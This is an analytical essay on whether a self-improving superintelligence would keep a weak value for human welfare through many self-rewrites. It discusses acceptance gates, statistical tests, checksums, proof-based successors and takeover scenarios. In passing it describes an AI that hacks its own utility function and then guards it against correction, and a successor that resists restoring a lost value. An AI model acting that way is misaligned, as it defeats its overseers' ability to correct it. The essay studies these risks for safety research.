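A weak value helps humans only if it is strong enough to secure what they need. Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of a superintelligence's income, so a value with a weight of a billionth would be enough to save it, but a weight of a trillionth would not. The patient agent would check a value with the first weight but not one with the second. If a value about humans were too weak for that agent to check, it would also be too weak to save the sunlight.

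Yudkowsky measures what an agent would give up by sparing humans as a share of the Sun's output. For an agent that could go on to reach other galaxies, Earth's sunlight would be less than 10⁻²⁹ of the starlight within reach, and most of the loss would come from delay. At Ord's rate, the agent would lose up to about 17 trillionths of S in the delay of a month or less that Greenblatt expected. Its threshold for checking equals the loss from a ten-day delay. So if sparing humans would delay the agent by more than ten days, any wish strong enough to make it spare them is also strong enough to be worth checking.

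Some ways of keeping people alive need fewer resources, so a wish might be strong enough to save people but too weak to be worth checking. Yudkowsky calculated that human bodies would need only about 800 gigawatts, around two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Greenblatt's digital copies would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. A wish with a weight of two trillionths might be enough for those copies, but the patient agent would not check it unless it had spare computers.

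The hurried agent would check a wish during the race only if its weight was above a tenth, though a weight above 4.5 ten-billionths would be enough to save Earth's sunlight once the race was over. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that an AI which had taken over would have a large motive to keep humans alive, meaning one above a thousandth. A motive of a thousandth would still be a hundred times too weak for the hurried agent to check.

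## Would a test of overall performance notice that a weak value was gone?

An agent without the resources to check each value separately could instead test the new version's overall performance. Most AI systems that improve themselves already rely on such a test, or *gate*. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in an environment, gives the standard rule that the new version replaces the old one only if its success rate on later tasks does not fall. Many systems use a weaker test, such as checking that new code compiles. Hamm and Zhang report in *TAME* (2026) that when language models revise their own answers or instructions, the usual gate keeps a revision if it raises an average score.

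For the pi agent, a natural overall score is U divided by S, which runs from 0 to 1. If a rewrite destroyed the agent's wish about humans and changed nothing else, this score would fall by at most a millionth, the weight of the wish. The rewrite could still pass if the fall was too small to measure or was within the gate's tolerance. If the rewrite also improved something else, the score might not fall at all.

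### Losses too small to measure

Test scores depend partly on which tasks are in the test and often on luck, so the closer two versions are in performance, the more trials it takes to tell them apart.

The Statistical Gödel Machine is a gate designed to cope with this noise. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine (2003) rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for complex learning systems, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with statistical tests. The machine freezes the proposed version, runs it and the old version on the same fresh tasks, and adopts the new version only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough.

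Each test has some chance of a false positive, and over many rewrites these chances add up. The machine therefore has an *error budget*, such as 5% for its whole lifetime. One way to divide the budget is to allow test number k a false-positive rate of

5% / (k × (k + 1)).

The first test is allowed a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, so the machine has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting a version that is no better than the one before it.

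Wu and colleagues also worked out how many trials are enough to detect a real improvement. Suppose that the difference between the two versions' scores lies between −1 and 1 on each trial and averages μ. If α is the acceptable chance of a false positive and β the acceptable chance of missing the improvement, it is enough to run

n > (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

trials. With both error rates at 5%, this is about 24/μ². A difference of 0.1 takes 2,400 trials, a difference of 0.001 takes 24 million, and a difference of a millionth takes 24 trillion.

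The formula is about gains, but swapping the two versions gives the same numbers for losses. About 30 trials would therefore be enough to show that the pi agent had completely lost interest in the digits, while 24 trillion would be enough to show that it had lost its wish about humans. At a million trials a second, 24 trillion would take nine months. An agent in a race could not wait that long, though one that faced no threat except the expansion of space could.

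These numbers are enough for one particular test, and a better test might need fewer. Wu and colleagues tried their machine on an image classifier. It adopted the first new version, which was about 12 percentage points more accurate, and rejected the second after 25,000 comparisons showed no improvement. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the second version got only five more right than the version it would have replaced. If that difference is real, the formula requires about 160 million comparisons to confirm it. But the two versions disagreed on only about 3.5% of the images, so the comparison is much less noisy than the formula assumes, and a standard approximation gives about 2.5 million.

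If the agent could calculate both scores exactly, a single comparison would reveal even a loss of one millionth. For a given amount of noise, though, a loss one tenth the size of another takes a hundred times as many trials to detect.

The error budget makes small differences even harder to confirm. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would detect a true gain of 0.1 within 512 trials. It would do so 29% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate, and 4.6% of the time at the stricter rate for the tenth test. No test with the same limits could detect the gain more than 73% of the time at the first rate or 15% at the second.

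Even so, this machine would probably reject a rewrite that only destroyed the wish about humans. Such a rewrite is no improvement, so the machine would adopt it at most 2.5% of the time, however few trials it ran. A machine that adopted whichever version scored higher would accept about half of such rewrites when the true difference is a millionth, because the scores would differ mostly by noise.

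Hamm and Zhang tested a gate of this simple kind on a small language model that rewrote its own instructions. When the model started from instructions that already worked well, the gate accepted 120 changes in ten runs, and 54 of them did not improve its score on a larger test.

### Losses within the tolerance

Developers may also give a gate a tolerance on purpose, for example to accept a slightly lower score from a new version that is faster or cheaper to run. If the pi agent's gate had a tolerance of a thousandth, a rewrite could destroy both its preference for tidy records and its wish about humans and still pass, because their weights add up to only about a tenth of that. More trials would not help, because the gate would allow the fall even if it were measured exactly.

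If a test like this is repeated, so that each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same could happen to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting companies update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time.

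In one simulation, a company repeatedly proposed new versions of a program that classifies patients as ill or healthy. A new version was acceptable if it improved sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and worsened neither by more than five percentage points. Each proposal worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25 points, and the company alternated which measure got worse.

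Over 200 rounds, a policy approved about ten versions when it compared each proposal only with the last approved version. On average over 50 runs, sensitivity fell from the original program's 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. Both drops exceeded the five points allowed at any one step. When the policy required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, both measures stayed at about 78%.

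Feng and colleagues chose these proposals to cause a decline, so the result shows what such a gate permits but is little evidence of how often a decline happens. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This time, comparing each proposal with the last approved version worked well, with both measures rising from about 70% to 80%. Comparing only with the original program gave about 75%, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still be accepted.

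Comparing with earlier versions limits how far the overall score can fall, but it does not protect a weak value. Losing the pi agent's wish about humans would lower the score by less than a tolerance of a thousandth, so the wish could disappear in the first rewrite. Even if the gate always compared new versions with the original, the agent could lose up to a thousand values of that weight before the score fell by more than the tolerance.

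### Losses outweighed by gains

Suppose the agent can measure its overall score exactly and rejects any rewrite that lowers it. One rewrite raises D, its success with the digits, by 0.001 but destroys its wish about humans. The first change adds 900 millionths to S and the second subtracts one millionth, so the rewrite passes.

Adopting the rewrite is the right decision by the agent's own values if the only alternative is to keep the old version. But the agent would have preferred the faster algorithm with the wish intact, and fixing a single error might have been enough to get it. The agent can't learn this from the overall score, which shows only that the total went up. The loss is accidental because the agent chose the rewrite without knowing that it would remove the wish.

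The Statistical Gödel Machine would not prevent this either, because the rewrite really does improve the score it tests. Gains that offset the loss of a value are probably a bigger threat to weak values than noise or tolerance, because an agent usually rewrites itself to gain something, and here a gain of just over a millionth outweighs the loss.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in another of Hamm and Zhang's experiments, where the language model had to solve six kinds of problem, each counting for a sixth of its score. In 13 of 30 runs with gates based only on the average, accuracy on at least one kind of problem fell at some stage to more than 20 percentage points below its starting level, though the average was above its own starting level each time. In one run, the first accepted change raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered accuracy on simple geometry from 29% to 8%.

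Later changes had repaired all these losses by the end of the runs. That may be because a sixth of the score is worth recovering, whereas restoring a value with a weight of a millionth would barely change the total.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found many such losses in AI agents that edit a document containing their own working instructions. If an edit lets the agent solve 41 new test items but makes it fail 40 that it could solve before, its score rises by one item, so the edit passes the usual acceptance test. Across five sets of tasks and four language models, accepted edits made agents fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items they could solve before. Some of these failures may be noise, since the same agent can solve an item once and fail it the next time.

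To address this, they compared the two versions item by item, gave extra weight to broken items, and accepted an edit only if its gains clearly outnumbered its losses. Accepted edits then broke at most 5.1% of solved items. The agents' final scores also rose in all 20 combinations of tasks and models, by 8.7 points on average. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Removing its limit on how much an update could damage existing abilities lowered test scores in all nine settings, by an average of 6.4 points.

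Developers who care only about the overall score have good reason to look for broken abilities that contribute noticeably to it, but they would have no such reason to look for the loss of a value with a weight of a millionth.

The measured score can also rise while the true score falls. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this can happen at every step of a series of updates, even if the gate makes no mistakes about the score it measures. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but exceeds the test's time limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough at one task and breaks another. The measured score goes up by one, so the gate accepts the update, but the true score goes down by one. After five updates, both scores are 5. With any even number of tasks, the same process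 brings both scores to half that number.

The gate misses the losses in this example because they all come after its time limit, not because anything is trying to deceive it. The proof shows that such a series of updates exists, but doesn't show how often real updates would follow one. But a wish that humans do well might affect what an agent does only years after a rewrite, so a short test could easily miss that the wish was gone.

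Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, but no fixed limit is long enough for every program. They also proved that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

### Testing one value at a time

The agent could instead test its weak value directly. If it measures H, how well humans do, separately from everything else, the value's weight no longer affects how many trials it needs. If destroying the wish lowered H from 1 to 0, for example, the formula would require only 24 trials.

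| Value | Weight (about) | Trials using the overall score | Trials using a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | 0.9 | 30 | 24 |
| Prime numbers | 0.1 | 2,400 | 24 |
| Tidy records | 0.0001 | 2.4 billion | 24 |
| Human welfare | 0.000001 | 24 trillion | 24 |

A separate test also deals with the other two problems. The agent can choose a tolerance that suits each value, and progress with the digits cannot make up for a fall in H. When Hamm and Zhang's gate compared accuracy on each kind of problem with its starting level, no kind fell by more than 20 points in any of 15 runs. Average accuracy rose by 37 points, compared with 40 when the same gate made no separate checks.

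A separate test is harder to arrange than the table suggests. The agent has to know that it has the value and be able to measure it. Hamm and Zhang note that their guarantees do not cover unmeasured behaviour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends rechecking tasks that a system could already do, but this works only for recorded tasks. A test of human welfare might also pass a version of the agent that only wanted humans to report doing well.

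The test must also include situations in which the value makes a difference. The pi agent would make most of its decisions the same way with or without its wish about humans. If the wish affected only one test situation in a thousand, the average difference would be at most a thousandth, and the agent would again need about 24 million trials. It could manage with 24 trials only if it knew which situations to test.

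Lu (2026) argues in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a better test score alone does not show that a new version will do better in use. Lu's method for choosing a successor compares the old and new versions on fresh tasks and makes a justified allowance for differences between the test and real use. That allowance could be large for the pi agent, because the agent cannot easily rehearse having control of the world.

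Finally, the agent must test each value in separate trials. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that all its measurements are within five percentage points of the truth. Hamm and Zhang's formula gives about 1,200 trials per value for six values, or 7,400 in total. For a thousand values, it gives about 2,300 trials per value, or 2.3 million in total.

Even if a test shows that the faster algorithm has destroyed the wish, the agent might not save it. Rejecting the rewrite would mean giving up 900 millionths of S to keep one millionth. The agent would do better to accept the rewrite, and to repair the damage only if the repair uses up less than a millionth of S. It also has to calculate whether the test is worth running, as it would for any other check.

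## What happens to a weak value over many rewrites?

A value has to come through every rewrite, so small risks add up. If each rewrite has the same independent chance p of destroying a value, the chance that the value is still there after N rewrites is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

The table applies this to the pi agent's four values, using each value's remaining chance of loss after the agent had checked it as much as was worthwhile.

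| Value | Chance of loss per rewrite | Survives 10 | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | 0.0001% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Prime numbers | 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Tidy records | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Human welfare | 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |

After 100 rewrites, the agent would almost certainly still want digits and primes. It would probably have lost its preference for tidy records, and it would have about one chance in 38,000 of still caring about humans.

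These figures assume that the agent treats each rewrite as if it were the last. An agent that looked further ahead would check its weak values even less at first, because there is little point in protecting a value now if a later rewrite will probably destroy it. Suppose the agent knows that it will rewrite itself 100 times and that all its utility will come after the last rewrite. Let V be what it is worth to the agent to bring a value safely through the present rewrite, in units of c/k. For each rewrite still to come, V falls by

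1 + ln(p₀ × V),

where the 1 is the risk that remains after checking and the logarithm is the checking itself. For the tidy records, V is 100 at the last rewrite. Working backwards, it falls below 10, the level at which checking stops being worthwhile, after 38 rewrites. So the agent would leave the records unchecked for the first 62 rewrites and check them only in the last 38. Their chance of surviving all 100 would be about 0.04%, and no longer 37%. The effect would be smaller if the agent gained utility steadily along the way, since keeping a value for even a few rewrites would then be worth something.

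### Errors with a common cause

The formula assumes that the risk in each rewrite is independent of the others, but successive versions of an agent share most of their code and probably their methods of checking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's method of rewriting has a flaw that destroys its wish about humans the first time it is used, and a 90% chance that the method is harmless. The risk in the first rewrite is 10%, as before. But if the wish survives that rewrite, it will survive all the others, so its chance of lasting through 100 rewrites is 90%.

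In one intermediate case, the risk is the same in every rewrite but could be anything from 0% to 20%, with an average of 10%. The wish then has about a 5% chance of surviving 100 rewrites, nearly 2,000 times the chance in the table.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* suggested that an AI of the kind he proposed would almost certainly abandon its purpose at some point. Another asked why an agent that acts for reasons would have a significant chance of reversing a decision without new evidence, and why that chance would be independent from one period to the next. They were discussing deliberate reversals, but the question about independence also applies to accidental changes.

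A common cause also means that one flaw could destroy several values together, and a flaw in how the agent recognises errors could lead every later version to approve faulty rewrites. A good record is only limited reassurance. Ten good rewrites in a row would almost rule out a flaw that ruined half of all rewrites, but they would be hardly any evidence against a flaw that ruined one in 10,000. Over 10,000 rewrites, that rarer flaw would have a 63% chance of ruining at least one.

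### Safer rewrites and fewer rewrites

A value can survive even an endless series of rewrites if the risk of losing it falls fast enough. If the chance of losing the wish about humans were 10% in the first rewrite, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and so on, the wish would have an 89% chance of lasting forever, because the risks add up to a finite total, as they do in the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget. If the risk fell more slowly, to 10% divided by n in rewrite number n, the total would grow without limit. The wish's chance of survival would then fall towards zero, reaching 59% after 100 rewrites and 12% after a billion.

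Yudkowsky set a much stricter standard in his post *What I Think, If Not Why*. He hoped for an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values, with guarantees that hold through "a billion sequential self-modifications". The model's kind of checking cannot come close to this. To have a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, a value can face a risk of only about one in 100 billion per rewrite. Even the agent's best-protected value, the digits of pi, faces a risk about 110,000 times as high.

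In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared an AI changing its own code to engineers designing a 155-million-transistor chip, which they cannot patch after selling it. Engineers prove such designs correct, and a mathematical proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He thought that if an agent could prove that each successor had the same values, the risks would not accumulate from one rewrite to the next. The proofs could still all rest on the same false assumption.

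Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen by default. He thought that an AI built with only shallow insight would at first improve itself haphazardly, through changes that helped on the whole but might introduce "value drift". Later it would become able to guarantee its improvements, and its values would then freeze for ever, so any value lost before then would stay lost. If the haphazard stage lasted 20 rewrites, the pi agent's preference for tidy records would have an 82% chance of reaching the freeze, and its wish about humans a 12% chance.

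The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also thought the early rewrites were more worrying than the later ones. In *Approximate Goal Preservation* (2020), he tried to work out mathematically whether small errors compound until an AI's goals are completely different. He tentatively concluded that an extremely powerful mind, produced by a long series of deliberate self-modifications, might keep roughly the same goals "in spirit". But he knew of no reason to expect this of an AI with human-like goals, which he thought was the likely start of such a series. Even the powerful mind could lose a weak value, because its goals could stay the same in spirit while a millionth of them changed completely.

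An agent could also make fewer rewrites. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI that understood the danger of misaligned successors might refuse to build any. This would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from misaligned AI, and aligning an improved version. The danger arises if an AI can improve itself before it can recognise the risk, but Salib thinks safer orders are much more likely.

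The pi agent's reluctance to rewrite itself would depend on what it could lose. Suppose a rewrite would gain it a thousandth of S. A 10% risk to its wish about humans is an expected loss of only a ten-millionth of S, far too little to outweigh the gain. The agent would refuse the rewrite only if it believed a stronger value was also at risk, and its wish about humans would then be safe for as long as it believed this.

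### Why a lost value stays lost

If a rewrite damages the pi agent's ability to multiply large numbers, the new version will compute fewer digits, find fewer primes and look after humans less well, so all its values give it a reason to repair the damage. If a rewrite removes the wish about humans, the new version will see nothing wrong, because it judges everything by the values it has left.

This difference matters more as the rewrites continue. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of breaking a certain ability and a 50% chance of repairing a broken one. In the long run, the agent will have that ability 83% of the time. A value with the same 10% risk and no chance of repair will eventually be lost for good, unless an earlier version set up an archive or some other way to restore it.

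Later versions might well find the fault that caused the loss, because it could threaten the digits next time. They would then fix the fault but would not restore the wish.

The new version would have a slight reason to keep the wish out. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI rewarded for playing chess that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that is always fully satisfied. It then only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back. That change was deliberate, but an agent changed by accident would have the same kind of motive, because goal-content integrity applies to whatever values an agent has now, including any that came from a mistake.

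How strongly the new version would resist restoring the wish depends on what it would lose. If looking after humans takes a billionth of the pi agent's resources, the new version would lose about a billionth of S by restoring the wish. The old version would have given up as much as a millionth of S to keep it. Anyone who could offer the new version slightly more than a billionth of S could therefore persuade it to take the wish back. But once the agent controlled everything within reach, there might be nobody left who could make such an offer.

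In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel suggests that some goals could recover without outside help, and distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A system may merely store a sentence that expresses the goal, which is easy to delete. The goal may be stable, meaning that when the system chooses to change itself, it makes only changes that keep the goal. Or the goal may be an attractor, a pattern that the mind's own activity keeps rebuilding. An attractor might grow back after a faulty rewrite. That seems most likely for a value connected to much of the agent's thinking, and less likely for a wish that affects almost none of its decisions.

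### What theorists have proved

Everitt and colleagues modelled an agent that, at each step, acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Whether this choice is dangerous depends on how the agent judges it.

An agent that judges the future by the utility function it will have then has a reason to give itself one that is easy to satisfy, as the chess player did. If an agent instead uses its present utility function but overlooks that a rewrite will change its later behaviour, it is indifferent between good and bad rewrites. It could ruin itself by accident, and its strong values would be in as much danger as its weak ones.

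The safe agent foresees how a rewrite will change its behaviour and judges the results by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the first version of such an agent chooses perfectly, every later version will also act perfectly by the first version's standards. If a proposed successor would make a poor choice after some event that the agent considers possible, adopting it has lower expected utility than keeping the present version, so a perfect agent will not adopt it. Any shortfall, however small, rules out a successor, so the theorem covers a value with a weight of a trillionth as fully as the main goal.

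The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might behave badly in others. More importantly, it assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do, in which case the agent would have no need to check anything.

Jakub Tětek and two colleagues, in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, allowed the agent to choose slightly less than perfectly. Their agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step, and it counts each step's utility γ times as much as that of the step before, where γ is a number below 1 called the *discount factor*. The most it can ever look forward to is 1/(1 − γ). Its choices may fall short of the best possible by up to ε in total expected utility. Without self-modification, the expected future loss never exceeds ε. With it, the loss at step t can be as large as

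ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

This happens because the first version discounts later losses. It counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, and the agent stays within its allowance as long as this is no more than ε. With ε at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, the agent can expect at most 100 units, so the allowance is one part in 100,000. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches all 100 units at around step 1,150. Making the agent ten times as accurate would delay this by only another 229 steps.

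To show that such a collapse is possible, Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent whose successive versions do everything right up to a certain step and everything wrong after it. The first version accepts this plan because the disaster is far enough away that the discounted loss is at most ε.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. They left the analysis of random errors to future work, and their model has no human operators who could correct the agent. The result also depends on the agent discounting the future. Someone who really cared as little about the distant future as the agent does would not mind the collapse, but it matters if the designers care about the long run and made the agent discount only to keep its calculations manageable.

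An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong information does not deteriorate, because each version goes on doing what is best according to the same nearly correct information. With the same γ, if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 at each step, it can lose up to 0.2 of the 100 units, and if its beliefs about the world are wrong by a similar amount, it can lose up to about 18, however long it runs. A weak value could still be missing, because a utility function that is wrong by 0.001 could leave out the wish about humans altogether, and the agent would then preserve the omission.

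Tětek and colleagues did not divide the agent's utility among several values, but their limit would allow an agent to lose a value worth less than ε in total immediately. The agent could lose a stronger value only after discounting had shrunk what remained of it below ε. If the pi agent had the example's ε and γ and lost just one of its values, the earliest it could do so would be as follows.

| Value | Worth at the start, out of 100 | Earliest step at which it can be lost |
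|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | 90 | 1,137 |
| Prime numbers | 10 | 918 |
| Tidy records | 0.01 | 231 |
| Human welfare | 0.0001 | 1 |

In this model, an agent can lose weak values sooner than strong ones, even without any assumption about how it divides its checking. But these are only the earliest times at which it could lose them, and an agent could stay within its allowance and keep all four values forever.

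### Which way errors push

The errors considered so far either destroy a value or leave it alone. Errors could also reverse a value, distort it, strengthen it or create a new one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) imagined an overflow that changed the utility an AI assigned to cheesecake from a thousandth to 10⁵⁰. An overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space a computer has set aside for it. The weak value would then be the only one that still mattered.

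Whether random errors damage weak values most depends on how the size of an error varies with the weight. Suppose first that every rewrite adds or subtracts a random amount, typically about a hundred-thousandth, from every weight. The digits, with a weight of 0.9, would hardly be affected. The wish about humans has a weight of only a millionth, so the noise would swamp it. After one rewrite, it would have a 46% chance of being negative, meaning the agent would slightly want humans to do badly. It would also have an 18% chance of being more than ten times as strong as before. Things the agent had never cared about would acquire weights of about the same size, so the wish would be lost among many accidental likes and dislikes.

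If the noise is instead proportional, each rewrite typically raises or lowers a weight by about 10% of its own size. A weight of a millionth would change by about a ten-millionth at a time. It could never reach zero or become negative, and it would be no more likely to halve than a weight of 0.9. The next table compares the two kinds of noise, treating the weights as separate numbers that need not add up to 1.

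| Value | Chance of losing over half its weight in 100 rewrites, fixed-size noise | The same, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi | practically 0% | 24% |
| Prime numbers | practically 0% | 24% |
| Tidy records | 31% | 24% |
| Human welfare | 50% | 24% |

With proportional noise, weak values no longer die first. But a wish that was only just strong enough to make the agent act would still be in danger. If looking after humans takes a billionth of the agent's resources, a wish with a weight of two billionths stops helping them once it halves, which has a 24% chance of happening. A wish with a weight of a millionth would have to become a thousand times weaker, which is extremely unlikely in 100 rewrites.

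Fixed-size noise can also eliminate a value if the agent deletes any value whose weight reaches zero. When the steps are small and equally likely to go up or down, a weight has a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold before it reaches zero. That chance is the same for strong and weak values, but weak ones reach zero much sooner. The preference for tidy records has a hundred times the weight of the wish about humans, so it would last about 10,000 times as many rewrites on average.

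Both kinds of error occur in ordinary computing. A program that stores weights to five decimal places will round a millionth down to zero. Most programs instead keep a fixed number of significant digits, which makes rounding errors roughly proportional to the number stored. Even then, a weak value can vanish when the program adds it to something large. A common format keeps about seven digits, so adding a trillionth to a total near 1 leaves the total unchanged. The agent would still store the value, but the value would not affect its decisions. A format with 16 digits would avoid this.

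An agent might instead keep its values as separate entries in a list, and a faulty rewrite might delete one at random. Every value would then face the same risk, whatever its weight. Weak values would still disappear first if the agent checked them less, but only because of the difference in checking.

Checking also affects which errors survive, because it catches those that would do the most harm by the agent's present values. If an error made cheesecake the agent's main goal, the agent would use nearly all its resources on cheesecake and compute hardly any digits, which a test of overall performance would probably detect. The same test would miss an error that made the wish about humans half of everything the agent cared about, because looking after humans would still take only a billionth of the agent's resources. This error would do the agent almost no harm, and it would make the wish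 much safer in later rewrites.

A test like this can also barely distinguish deleting the wish from reversing it, since neither can lower the agent's score by much more than a millionth. The difference could be enormous for humans. An agent without the wish would ignore them and might take the sunlight they needed, while one with the wish reversed would be willing to give up as much as a millionth of its resources to make sure they did badly.

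## Could one safeguard protect every value at once?

The pi agent neglected its wish about humans because each value needed a separate check. If one check covered all four values, the agent would run it for the sake of the digits, and the wish would get the same protection without any extra work. Whether such a check is possible depends largely on how the agent stores its values.

### Copying the goals exactly

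Suppose the agent keeps its utility function in a file, separate from the programs that do its thinking. When it rewrites itself, it replaces the programs and copies the file. The agent can test the copy with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from every bit of a file. One simple method treats the file as a very long number, divides it by a fixed prime and keeps the remainder. If the copy's remainder differs from the original's, the copy contains an error. With a 64-bit checksum, random damage has about one chance in 18 billion billion of going unnoticed.

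A checksum detects damage but cannot repair it. An *error-correcting code* stores extra information that makes repair possible. The simplest one keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. If random errors affect one bit in a million in each copy, the vote is wrong for about three bits in a trillion.

Neither method depends on what the bits mean. The weight 0.9 takes up as much space as the weight 0.000001, and an error in either changes the checksum. If checking the whole file took no more effort than checking one value did in the first model, the agent would reduce every value's chance of loss to 0.0001% per rewrite. Its wish about humans would then have a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rewrites, up from one in 38,000.

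In his 2013 post, Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect themselves by storing data "redundantly and with error detection" and spreading it over different locations, because damage is usually local. He also expected them to represent their utility functions explicitly as they redesigned themselves, which would give them a file to protect. But spreading out copies would not help if every copy installed the same faulty rewrite.

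### An unchanged file with a new reader

A goal file does nothing until a program reads it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a program's description of itself. A finite program cannot contain a literal copy of itself, because a part is shorter than the whole. It has to store a coded description instead, along with machinery that decodes it.

If a rewrite changes how the agent decodes the file, the goals can change while the file stays the same. The pi agent's entry about digits might need only arithmetic, but its entry about humans might refer to a concept of "human" that the agent learned from experience. Suppose a rewrite gives the agent a better model of the world, in which the same label also covers statues and photographs. The checksum would still match, even though the meaning of the entry had changed.

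The agent could copy the old concept along with the file, but the concept may depend on much of the old world model, which the rewrite was supposed to improve. Otherwise, it has to translate each entry into the new model and check it. It would quickly notice a mistake about the digits because its output would be wrong, but a mistake about humans might not show for years, so it would ration its checking again.

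Even so, exact copying could help a great deal. If damage to the file caused nine tenths of the original 10% risk, and changes in how the agent reads the file caused the rest, a checksum would cut the risk to about 1% per rewrite. The wish would then have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. The wish would be safer still if the agent described all its values in one formal language, because a fault in reading that language would probably spoil the digits too, and the agent would repair the fault to protect them.

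### Proof before change

An agent could also require a proof that a rewrite is good before making it. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such an agent in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and whatever it knows about its environment. Its proof searcher, a part of the program, looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

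If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so before it adopts a rewrite it must prove that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. This gives weak values some protection that a test of overall performance does not. Suppose the machine finds the rewrite that improves the digits by 0.001 and destroys the wish about humans. It could not prove that switching now was better if it could expect to find the same improvement with the wish intact and would lose less than a millionth of S by waiting. It could wait about 5,000 years if the loss came from galaxies moving out of reach as space expands, but only about nine seconds if it were in a race with a 1% daily chance of defeat.

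The proofs depend on the axioms. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms makes the total reward rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A wish that humans do well is much harder to write down, and if the axioms describe it wrongly, the machine will preserve the wrong description. The machine must also ignore any change that it cannot prove useful, even if the change would help.

Proofs about successors raise another difficulty, because an agent cannot predict everything a cleverer successor would do. If it could, it would already be as clever as the successor. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about such a system without predicting its exact actions. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had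 good reason to believe it was trying to win.

For an agent's values, the equivalent would be a proof that the successor chooses whatever it expects to score best on U. A single proof would cover every term in U, however small its weight. In a technical report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015).

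The main obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that X is true whenever the system can prove X, then it can already prove X. A system that accepted all its own future proofs in advance could therefore prove anything, including contradictions. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent. An agent can avoid this by building only successors with weaker axioms than its own, but it may then run out of axioms to give up.

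Trusting successors too easily causes a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that has to press a button once might leave it to the next version, which leaves it to the one after, so no version ever presses it. A forum post on open problems in the field, *Vingean Reflection*, describes two constructions that avoid both difficulties, though it does not present them as a final solution.

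*Embedded Agency* notes that the results it reviews cover only limited kinds of agent, such as *satisficers*, which aim for a good enough outcome. This limitation is serious for weak values because a satisficer that wanted a score of at least 0.999 could trust a successor to reach it even if the successor had lost its wish about humans. A gate with a tolerance of a thousandth would let the same loss pass.

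### What no checker can do

Moser and colleagues prove that no checker can be perfect by constructing a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it. This makes either verdict wrong, and the same problem arises for checkers that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies similar reasoning to properties a system already has. No algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. The paper concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting safety certificates.

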